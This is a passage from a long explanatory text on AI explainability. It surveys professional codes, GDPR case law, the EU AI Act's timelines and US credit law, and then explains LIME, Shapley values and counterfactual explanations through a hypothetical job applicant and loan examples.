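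A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. The software firm could therefore give the chain's recruiters a manual and claim compliance. Winfield and colleagues call such a bare claim misleading and want companies to report the result for each group. But even a full report might contain little for Ana. She does not operate the network, so she fits best in the general public. The requirements the paper describes for that group concern whether a system identifies itself, gives warnings and discloses what data it collects. None of the five groups is made up of the people a system makes decisions about, which is a serious gap in a standard that covers loan recommendations.

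Companies also choose whether to use the standard. A company that doesn't use it can't claim that it does, but faces no other consequence unless a regulator or customer requires the standard.

### The American Medical Association's policy

Doctors, unlike AI engineers, have a strong profession, and they increasingly use AI. A survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of physicians in the United States, found that the share of doctors using some type of AI tool rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024 (Robeznieks, 2025, *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*). In June 2025 the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, adopted a position on explainability that is much more demanding than ACM's.

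The policy makes explainable AI, backed by data on safety and efficacy, "the expected form" of AI tools in clinical use. Exceptions should be rare and justified, and they still need the safety and efficacy data. The AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee E* (2025), the record of the meeting, shows that the words "and justified" were added to the draft. With that addition, a developer who wants an exception has to argue for it.

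An explanation of how a tool reached its output counts only if a qualified human can interpret it and act on it. The AMA's Council on Science and Public Health, which wrote the report behind the policy, illustrated this with an imaginary tool that advises on antibiotics. An opaque version returns only "treat" or "do not treat", so a physician who follows it cannot tell a patient why. An explainable version compares the patient with 5,000 similar people and reports an 80% chance of a mild viral infection and a 5% chance of a severe bacterial one. It then weighs the side effects of treatment and the risk of antibiotic resistance. This explanation is useful mainly because it lets an expert find reasons to disagree. The physician might notice that the tool has left out important evidence, such as a laboratory culture that would settle the matter, and give the advice less weight.

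The draft had "trained expert" where the final text has "qualified human". Another AMA policy defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, although the AMA's press release refers to "physicians, and other qualified humans". On either reading, the patient does not have to understand the explanation. The physician receives it and decides what to pass on.

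The policy also states that only independent third parties, such as regulators or medical specialty societies, should decide whether an algorithm is explainable. This is sensible because developers profit from the label, but the policy gives the third parties no procedure for deciding. A second council report, in the AMA's *Reference Committee E* (2026), found no consensus on which methods provide faithful or useful explanations, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

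The delegates decided that intellectual property deserves some protection but should not outweigh the need for explainability in medicine, where patients have a right to transparency. ACM's 2022 principles contain a compromise that may be easier to put into practice. Developers can cite trade secrecy to limit access to a system to qualified people, but not to prevent independent scrutiny altogether.

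Finally, explainability is no substitute for other proof of safety and efficacy, such as randomised clinical trials. Whether such proof could replace explanations is a separate dispute. The AMA's council described a commercial tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that raised alerts for 18% of hospital patients but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Outside researchers discovered this by measuring the tool's performance. A good explanation of every alert would have helped clinicians dismiss false alarms, but it could not have helped them find the patients for whom the tool raised no alert.

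The policy is firmly worded but binds no developer. It commits the AMA to a position that it can press on regulators and legislators. The AMA's standing policy on AI, reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), acknowledges that anything less than law is weak: "Voluntary agreements or voluntary compliance is not sufficient."

### What the AMA added in 2026

In June 2026 the delegates adopted softer wording on physicians' own tools. The council had proposed that the AMA promote explainability so that physicians could accurately verify and validate a tool's recommendations, but some who testified objected that explainability "is not always feasible". According to the preliminary record in the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee E* (2026), the delegates instead agreed that physicians should have "sufficient information to make sound clinical decisions". Depending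 on the tool, this may include the grading of the medical evidence and its sources. The 2025 policy still stands, but information about evidence is different from an explanation of how a tool reached its output.

The delegates demanded more of health insurers. They resolved to seek laws under which an insurer that uses AI to refuse coverage must disclose the tool's "specific clinical logic", its evidence and its version history. The original proposal would have required disclosure only to physicians, but an amendment added the insured patient. Insurers would also have to audit such tools at least once a year and after any material change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said AI "should never function as an unaccountable black box".

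The insured patient is in much the same position as Ana, and such a law would give an affected person an explanation directly. The AMA's standing policy, as Tyroch reproduces it, already held that patients affected by an insurer's automated system must have access to the coverage criteria, the clinical guidelines and the results behind the decision. Neither demand applies to physicians themselves. At the same meeting, the delegates deleted a clause that would have made any clinician who uses AI to create a medical record completely responsible for its accuracy. A committee had reported concerns about making physicians solely accountable for AI-generated content. That objection is reasonable where a developer's error is hard to spot, but it means the profession is asking insurers to explain their tools while hesitating to take full responsibility for the tools it uses itself.

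Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reported that the delegates wanted legislation to require that autonomous and semi-autonomous tools be used at the direction of the treating physician and have auditable data on safety and efficacy. Such tools would also have to follow existing AMA policy, so the 2025 position on explainability would apply indirectly.

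### Lawyers and the duty of competence

The American Bar Association instead places the duty on the user. Its model rules, which states adapt and enforce, require lawyers to provide "competent representation". In July 2024 the association advised that lawyers who use generative AI must reasonably understand the capabilities and limits of the particular tool and check its output as far as the task requires. The advice does not require lawyers to become experts in the technology or anyone to explain how the model works.

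Courts can punish lawyers who fail to check what an AI system gives them. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The lawyers could not use the model's opacity as a defense, because they could have caught the error by looking up the cases, without understanding how the model worked.

This arrangement works because a lawyer can check a citation without relying on the model that produced it. The supermarket's recruiter can't check the network's prediction this way, because no record will show whether Ana would have stayed a year. A competent recruiter can therefore learn the network's general weaknesses and still be unable to tell that 41% is wrong. A duty of competence can replace an explanation when the user can check the output directly, as with a quotation or a calculation, but it is a poor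 replacement when the output is a prediction about a person.

The texts differ in whom they address, how strongly they word the request, and what happens to those who ignore it.

| Text | Addressed to | Relevant wording | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM Code (2018) | Computing professionals | "Should" disclose capabilities, limits and problems | Up to loss of ACM membership |
| ACM statements (2017, 2022) | Institutions, then their managers | "Encouraged" to explain procedures and decisions | None |
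| IEEE 7001 | Organisations that choose to apply it | Must have the property to claim the level | Loss of the claim |
| AMA policy (2025) | Developers and regulators of clinical AI | Explainable AI "should be the expected form" | None |
| Bar association's model rule | Lawyers, through state rules | "Shall" be competent | Up to loss of licence |

Only the ACM Code and the lawyers' rule allow a professional body to punish an individual, and neither requires an explanation of an AI system's output. The ACM statements and the AMA policy, which do call for such explanations, carry no penalties. Professional bodies therefore recommend explaining AI outputs, but doing so is not yet a professional obligation like a doctor's duty of confidentiality.

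### Whether a duty can bind where nobody can meet it

There may be a good reason for the weak verbs. An old principle in ethics, "ought implies can", holds that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If no one can explain in detail why a large network produced a given output, no one can owe Ana that explanation. The AMA's council came close to this view when it wrote that true explainability may never be possible for AI, and ACM accepted in 2017 and 2022 that a detailed explanation is sometimes not feasible.

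The objection does not excuse a developer who refuses to disclose a readable model, because that developer is able to explain it. Nor does it excuse a buyer who could have insisted on better information before signing the contract. Even an organisation that cannot describe a network's full mechanism may be able to tell Ana what data it held about her, which would have been enough to expose the error.

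Even if the chain really cannot explain the network's decisions, nobody forced it to use the network. Its duty can be conditional: *if you use a system to decide about people, be able to explain its decisions*. An organisation that cannot explain the decisions can still meet this duty by not using the system, so the duty never requires the impossible. Similarly, a surgeon who lacks the skill for an operation still has a duty to operate safely, and so must not perform it.

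Professional bodies already accept that some systems should not be used. Under the ACM Code, a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment or should not be deployed. Baeza-Yates and Matthews rule out projects with no clear scientific basis, such as inferring personality from photographs of faces. Under the AMA's standing policy, as reproduced by Tyroch, medical institutions should not use AI whose risks they cannot mitigate, and buyers should consider carefully whether to use a product if its developer withholds information about it. These rules concern danger, bad science and missing information. None of them forbids a system merely because nobody can explain its outputs, so the reply goes further than the professions have.

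The reply also affects who owes the duty to explain. The supermarket chain can decide not to use the network. The engineer who built it can warn the chain or resign, but usually cannot stop the sale. A physician may work in a hospital that requires a particular tool. The AMA opposes such requirements, and holds that when a mandate prevents people from reducing a risk, whoever issued it should bear the liability. The same principle suggests that the organisation that chooses to deploy a system is mainly responsible for explaining it, while individual professionals should warn honestly about what nobody can explain.

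However, not deploying a system can also do harm, and the people harmed may be those the duty was supposed to protect. The AMA's council cited a program that detected type 2 diabetes with over 70% accuracy from recordings of people speaking 11 words. Nobody knows exactly how the disease changes the voice. If trials showed that the program was safe and useful, a strict rule against unexplained tools would deny patients a cheap and painless screening test. The developer's best argument would be that the test is worth more than an explanation, rather than that an explanation is impossible. Under the AMA's "rare and justified" exceptions, the developer could make that argument but would have to prove it. The supermarket chain would find it much harder to make, because its recruiters could go back to reading applications themselves.

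## What the law requires to be explained

Professional bodies mostly recommend explanations, but some laws require them. In the European Union, the main such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. Scholars argued for years about whether it contains a right to an explanation, until the EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that it does.

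### The dispute over the GDPR

The argument was about how to read three parts of the regulation together:

- *Article 22* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person bring in a human, express a view and contest the decision.
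- *Articles 13 to 15* require organisations that make such decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 apply when the organisation obtains the data, and Article 15 applies when the person asks.
- *Recital 71*, in the preamble, lists almost the same safeguards as Article 22 but adds a right to "an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but are not binding.

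In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, published two years before the GDPR took effect, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) predicted that the law would "effectively create" a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation must at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that a person could tell which inputs matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. They noted that the duties to notify people in intelligible language would help with secrecy and lack of expertise, but not with the complexity of neural networks. Because fines could reach €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever was greater, they expected strong demand for models that people can interpret.

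The following year Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the GDPR contains no right to have a specific decision explained. A lender can describe how its scoring system works before anyone applies, by listing the kinds of data it uses and what the score is for. Only after scoring an applicant can it say which of her data counted and how heavily. Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation requires only the general description:

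1. Article 22 lists the binding safeguards, and an explanation is not among them.
2. The omission looks deliberate. The European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation, but the final text mentions one only in the preamble.
3. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation collects data, and at that point there is no decision to explain.
4. Article 15, judging by how courts and authorities applied the directive that preceded the GDPR, covers only how the system works in general.

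They called what was left a "right to be informed". They added that even a true right to explanation would be narrow, because Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions with serious effects. A company might avoid Article 22 by giving an employee a trivial part in the process.

Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, objected that both papers had neglected the most relevant words, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The information has to be meaningful to the person it concerns, who is presumably not an expert. They proposed testing this by what the information enables that person to do, such as contest the decision or work out whether they have a claim for discrimination. They opposed requiring one form of explanation, such as a list of the main factors, because some networks might be easier to explain in another way. They also wrote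 that nobody can lawfully use a technology that cannot provide what the law requires, which makes the duty conditional, like the supermarket chain's.

Wachter and colleagues had a strong case on Article 22, where the drafting history supports them. Their case on Article 15 was weaker, because a person can make a request under it after the decision, when the organisation has something specific to explain. The court decision that settled the matter concerned Article 15.

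### A refused phone contract in Vienna

In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused to give or extend a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK. The company relied on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that rates people's creditworthiness, whose automated assessment had found that her finances were not good enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order in court. It had already given her a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting", and it argued that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information did not enable CK to understand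 how the firm had arrived at her score.

That ruling became final, but the firm gave her nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to do so. The city refused because it thought the firm had already done enough, so CK took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over. The expert said the firm should at least give CK her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said it should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

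The court also found clear signs that the firm's account was false. The information CK received showed that she had very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An applicant who received such an account would not know what to contest. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what Article 15 entitles a person to know.

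In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. CK could therefore pursue the rating firm as well as the phone company.

### What the Court of Justice decided

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. Its main reason was that people cannot effectively use their Article 22 right to contest automated decisions if they do not understand the reasons for them.

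The judges used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15. Wachter and colleagues had accepted that recitals can be used this way when an article is ambiguous, but the judges rejected their conclusion. The judgment's reasoning is close to the test that Selbst and Powles had proposed.

The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and must let her understand which of her data the organisation used and how. It must also be concise and in plain language, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A printout of a network's learned numbers would not be enough either. An organisation must give this explanation even if its system is complex.

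The Court left it to the judges in Vienna to decide what explanation would be enough for CK, but suggested that they could accept a counterfactual one.

The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible but false explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK one profile and based the refusal on another, it had to explain the difference. But CK may still be unable to test the new explanation herself, because the list of scores that the expert recommended contains other people's data. The authority or court would have to see the list first and decide how much of it to show her.

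Article 15 also entitles people to see their data so that they can check it. If Ana had applied for her job in the EU, this might have helped her more than any explanation of the network. The preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example of an automated decision, and the supermarket chain rejected everyone below 60% without review. Ana could ask for her data and find three years of unemployment that never happened. Although the software firm's program created that gap, she could still ask to see it, because the Court counts data that an organisation generates about someone as personal data. She could then demand a correction.

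### How courts should weigh trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to explain further, citing its trade secret. Under the judgment, a company cannot make that decision itself. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

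Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a member state cannot decide in advance how to balance the right of access against trade secrets. The GDPR's preamble states that access should not harm trade secrets, but also that this should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". Where possible, the authority or court should choose a way of informing the person that protects the secret. For example, it might let a rating firm keep its exact weights secret but make it tell an applicant that her address lowered her score.

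The judgment does not rank the interests, so authorities may balance them differently. But it removes the advantage a company gained by invoking secrecy and waiting for the applicant to give up. ACM's 2022 principles had recommended a similar compromise, but ACM cannot enforce it.

CK waited more than five years between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, which only settled how the court in Vienna must interpret the law. *Enslaving the Algorithm*, a paper from the early debate about the GDPR, warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which rights to information give people the illusion of a remedy. It argued that individual rights in privacy law put too much work on ordinary people, and recommended greater use of other tools, such as impact assessments and agencies that act on users' behalf. CK's case supports the warning, since few people would litigate for years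 over a €10 phone contract. Later applicants will benefit from the precedent, but they still have to know that they can ask for an explanation.

They also have to show that the decision was fully automated. The EU's data protection authorities took the view in 2017 that a decision still falls under Article 22 if the human role is only a token one, and that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision for the review to count. If a recruiter at the supermarket had seriously considered Ana's score along with the rest of her application, the right that CK won would probably not cover the refusal.

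### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement. According to draft European Commission guidelines described by Kowalski (2026) in *AI Act*, human involvement does not change whether a system counts as high-risk.

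Under Article 13, the company that builds a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. It is therefore the supermarket's staff who must be able to interpret Ana's score. Like the AMA's policy on clinical tools, the article requires the output to make sense to a professional.

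Ana's own right would come from Article 86, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

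According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the right applies even if a human made the final decision, and the person must ask the deployer for the explanation, since the provider's job is to equip the deployer with information. Safety components in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply, are exempt. Article 86 applies only as far as other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated decisions.

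An explanation under Article 86 could contain less than CK was entitled to. The supermarket might tell Ana that the score had excluded her before any recruiter read her application, and that the main element was a long gap in employment. That would describe the system's role and the decision, but not how the network processed her data. It would be enough for Ana, because she would see that the gap was a mistake. It would help less if the facts were correct and the problem was how the network combined them.

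The AI Act sets separate documentation duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but these duties do not give affected people a right to an explanation.

### Which duties the EU postponed

Most of these rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It postpones many duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were late.

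| Provision | Who owes what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider makes the output interpretable for the deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Article 26(11) | The deployer tells people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | The deployer explains a decision to an affected person who asks | 2 August 2026 |

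Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026. The amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 26, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the list of changes has no entry between Articles 77 and 95. Under the amended timetable, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, 2 August 2026 is the default for provisions without a date of their own, including Article 86.

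It is much less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

The transitional rule in Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same account. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The wording exempts "operators", including deployers, from the whole Act except its list of banned practices. If courts take it literally, Article 86 does not yet cover any private employer's system, and it will never cover Ana's network unless the software firm significantly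 redesigns it.

An early start for Article 86 would make sense for three reasons. The legislators amended dozens of articles but left it unchanged. They justified the delay by the lack of standards, but a deployer does not need a technical standard to tell someone why it refused her. The preamble also describes the exemption as a way to give *providers* more time. But these reasons do not change the wording of Article 111, so a deployer who refuses to explain a decision today has a serious defence.

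Even if Article 86 already applies, people may not know when to use it. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) records that the deployer's duty to tell people about the system, in Article 26(11), also has a grace period. Until December 2027, therefore, someone like Ana could have a right to ask about a system even though no one is obliged under the AI Act to tell her it exists.

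For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request in the EU, but it could change too. The Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of the same package. The amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but lenders there have had to give reasons for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons. A lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

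The regulation's official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. The lender must give its actual reasons, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan. One of the commentary's examples is the age of her car. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. A lender can therefore comply with the law by naming the kind of strange pattern that Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitive, without justifying it.

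In May 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a circular on how this applies to complex algorithms. The CFPB (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on such algorithms. According to Cooley's summary, *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), using a model may itself break the law if it is so complex that the lender cannot identify the reason for a refusal. The circular therefore also treated the duty as conditional.

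The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, as NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) notes. It withdrew 66 other guidance documents at the same time. The Act and Regulation B did not change, so lenders still have to give specific reasons, and neither makes an exception for complex models. Applicants can still sue. But the bureau no longer publicly holds that a lender's inability to understand its own model is no defence, and a lender may reasonably expect less pressure to prove that its stated reasons are the real ones.

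American law covers less than the GDPR, since it would give Ana no right to an explanation when an employer turns her down. For loans, however, it is easier to use, because it applies whether a person or a program made the decision, and the lender must at least tell the applicant that she can ask for reasons. If Ana had been refused a loan because of the same date error, the notice might have listed "length of employment" as the reason. After three years in her job, she would have suspected a mistake, but the notice would not have shown her the false record.

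### Owing an explanation without having the evidence

The organisation that owes an explanation often bought its system from someone else. American lenders that use another company's model must still comply with the credit law, as a 2022 article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, warned. Article 86 likewise makes the deployer responsible. But a buyer may have only a small part of what it needs to give the explanation, as Ana's case shows.

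| Needed to explain Ana's refusal | Who has it |
|---|---|
| The form she submitted, with a blank end date | The supermarket chain |
| Her score of 41% and the threshold of 60% | The supermarket chain |
| The three-year gap that the program created from the blank date | The software firm |
| The version of the network that scored her | The software firm |
| The effect of the gap on her score | Nobody, until the firm works it out |

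Even if the chain searched its records thoroughly and honestly, it might find only a form, a score and a threshold. It could then tell Ana only that her score was too low, which she could already have guessed.

Real systems often involve more companies than this. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) describes decisions that emerge from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions, often under the control of different organisations. Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log its inputs and outputs, but they may not log the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update or replace their models, so without a record of the versions, it may be impossible to establish which one produced a decision that someone contests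 months later.

The GDPR avoids part of this problem where the supplier counts as the decision-maker. Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation and also had the formula and the data. Ana might likewise be able to demand an explanation from the software firm, since the chain relied entirely on the firm's score. But if the firm only processes applications on the chain's instructions, the GDPR puts the duty on the chain, and Ana depends on the chain getting an answer from its supplier.

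The AI Act addresses this problem in Article 13, which requires suppliers to give deployers the information they need to interpret the output. Because of the postponement, Article 13 applies only from December 2027, while the deployer's duty to explain under Article 86 formally applies from August 2026. For those 16 months, a deployer may have to explain a system whose supplier has no matching duty under the Act to help. Even after that, instructions written for every customer will not show the supermarket what happened to one applicant's form.

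The supermarket chain could deal with much of this in its contract by requiring the software firm to store, with each score, the version of the network and the exact input values, and to answer questions about individual applicants within a few days. A chain that signs without such terms chooses to go without this information, and under the GDPR it cannot use the network's complexity as an excuse. The stored values would have shown Ana's three-year gap at once, but not how much it had lowered her score, because the network combines it with 39 other inputs. To find that out, the firm needs a method for explaining an opaque model.

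## The view that opaque models can be explained after the fact

Without changing its network, the software firm could try to find out how much the three-year gap lowered Ana's score. Many researchers favour this approach for opaque models in general. The organisation keeps the most accurate model it can get and uses a separate method to explain each output.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, point out that a simple model is its own best explanation. On large datasets, however, the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Giving up accuracy can hurt people. If an opaque model detects more of the patients likely to return to hospital than a readable one does, a hospital that switches to the readable model will miss some of them. An after-the-fact method is meant to let the hospital keep the opaque model and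 still explain its predictions. Many such methods also work with any model, because they require only its inputs and outputs. A bank could therefore use the same method to compare three suppliers' models.

Supporters also argue that explanations expose faults that accuracy figures hide. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but explanations of individual results showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" were about atheism. On web pages about the same subjects, the program's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher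 on the web pages (69%). Most people without expertise in machine learning could tell from the explanations that the second version would work better in practice, even though the first had scored higher on the original test.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to produce these explanations. A winding road looks straight over a few metres, and LIME similarly relies on a complicated model behaving simply for inputs close to the one in question. To explain how a model classified a post, LIME does the following:

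1. It makes thousands of copies of the post and deletes random words from each.
2. It runs the opaque model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the outputs from the words present, using no more than, say, ten words.

The explanation consists of those ten words and their weights in the formula. Mathematically, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

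Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, z is each altered copy in turn, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The sum measures how poorly g matches f around this one post, and LIME doesn't fit g to f elsewhere.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by applying it to readable models that used at most ten words per prediction, so they already knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of those words on average. This is encouraging, but LIME is least needed for models that people can already read.

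They also deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model learned to detect snow. They showed its results to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 trusted the model. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 still did.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model's behaviour changes sharply even close to the case in question, there may be no simple formula that describes it faithfully. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME also adds uncertainty when it samples random copies and fits a formula to them. A user who sees only the final list of words may overlook this uncertainty.

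### Shapley values: dividing up the score

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applicants and approves anyone who scores at least 35. Ben, who has a low income and high debt, scores 10. The bank compares him with a reference applicant whose income and debt are average. It also runs the network on two invented applicants, each of whom shares only one of Ben's problems.

| Applicant | Score | Decision |
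|---|---|---|
| Reference: average income, average debt | 50 | Approved |
| Low income only | 40 | Approved |
| High debt only | 30 | Refused |
| Ben: low income and high debt | 10 | Refused |

Ben scores 40 points less than the reference applicant. Low income alone lowers the score by 10 points, and high debt alone lowers it by 20. An applicant loses the other 10 only by having both, so the bank needs a rule for dividing those points between income and debt.

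In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed to it. Applied to Ben, the method changes the reference applicant into him one input at a time, in every possible order:

- *Income first:* low income takes the score from 50 to 40 (−10), then high debt takes it from 40 to 10 (−30).
- *Debt first:* high debt takes the score from 50 to 30 (−20), then low income takes it from 30 to 10 (−20).

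The *Shapley value* of an input is its average effect over all the orders. For income this is (−10 − 20)/2 = −15, and for debt it is (−30 − 20)/2 = −25. Together they account for the 40 points. The general formula for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have Ben's values and the others have the reference values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, which is always ½ when there are two inputs.

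Ana's network has 40 inputs, which makes more than a trillion sets, so in practice a program has to estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee developed a family of such estimates called SHAP, which usually replaces the single reference applicant with an average over many people. They also proved that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions for this kind of *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output:

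- The shares add up to the full difference in score.
- A missing input gets no share.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes more, its share does not fall.

The method appeals to anyone who has to defend an explanation, partly because this proof seems to rule out arbitrary choices.

### Counterfactual search: the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations, like the one about Ana's employment gap, to help people understand decisions, contest them and change future ones. To generate one, a program looks for the input closest to the applicant's own that gets a different decision.

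Correcting Ben's debt alone raises his score to 40, which is enough for approval, while correcting his income alone raises it only to 30. Correcting both also works, but changes more than necessary. The bank can therefore tell him, "We would have approved your loan if your debt had been average." A finer search might show that a smaller reduction in debt would be enough.

Ben could not have learned this from the Shapley values. If he treated them as the points he could regain, he would expect a score of 35 after correcting his debt and 25 after correcting his income, but the actual scores are 40 and 30. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) likewise notes that attributions and counterfactuals are answers to different questions.

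Counterfactual search also depends on choices. To find the "closest" applicant, a program needs a common scale for income and debt, and a different scale may lead to a different answer. Unless somebody restricts the search, it may also produce changes that nobody can make, such as becoming ten years younger.

### One refusal, two correct attributions

Suppose the bank instead compares Ben with a reference applicant who has the same low income but average debt, and who scores 40. Ben's income no longer differs from the reference applicant's, so its share is 0, and the debt's share is −30. Ben, the network and the refusal are unchanged, and the bank has applied the formula correctly both times.

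The first attribution explains why Ben scored lower than an average applicant, and the second why he scored lower than other people on his income. As Miller found, people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the reference sets the alternative. *Do not explain without context* (2021) shows this with a credit model, comparing one applicant with all applicants, with those who defaulted and with those who repaid. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that people should choose the reference deliberately, to fit their question, rather than leave it as a technical setting.

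The choice of reference can affect the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes a form of Shapley value for stating the reasons that American law requires in these cases. With the first reference, Ben's notice would list debt and income, but with the second it would list only debt. The issue is more serious for a regulator, because a lender that compares applicants only with others from the same postcode will always find that postcode has a share of zero, even if the network relies on it heavily. A regulator therefore cannot interpret the shares without knowing the reference.

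Anyone using Shapley's idea to explain a model must choose how to apply it, as well as choosing a reference. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several methods and finds that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". Some can assign a share to an input that the model never uses. This may happen when a method guesses unknown inputs from known ones. If people with low incomes tend to have high debts, learning that Ben's income is low will lower his expected score, even if the network uses only debt.

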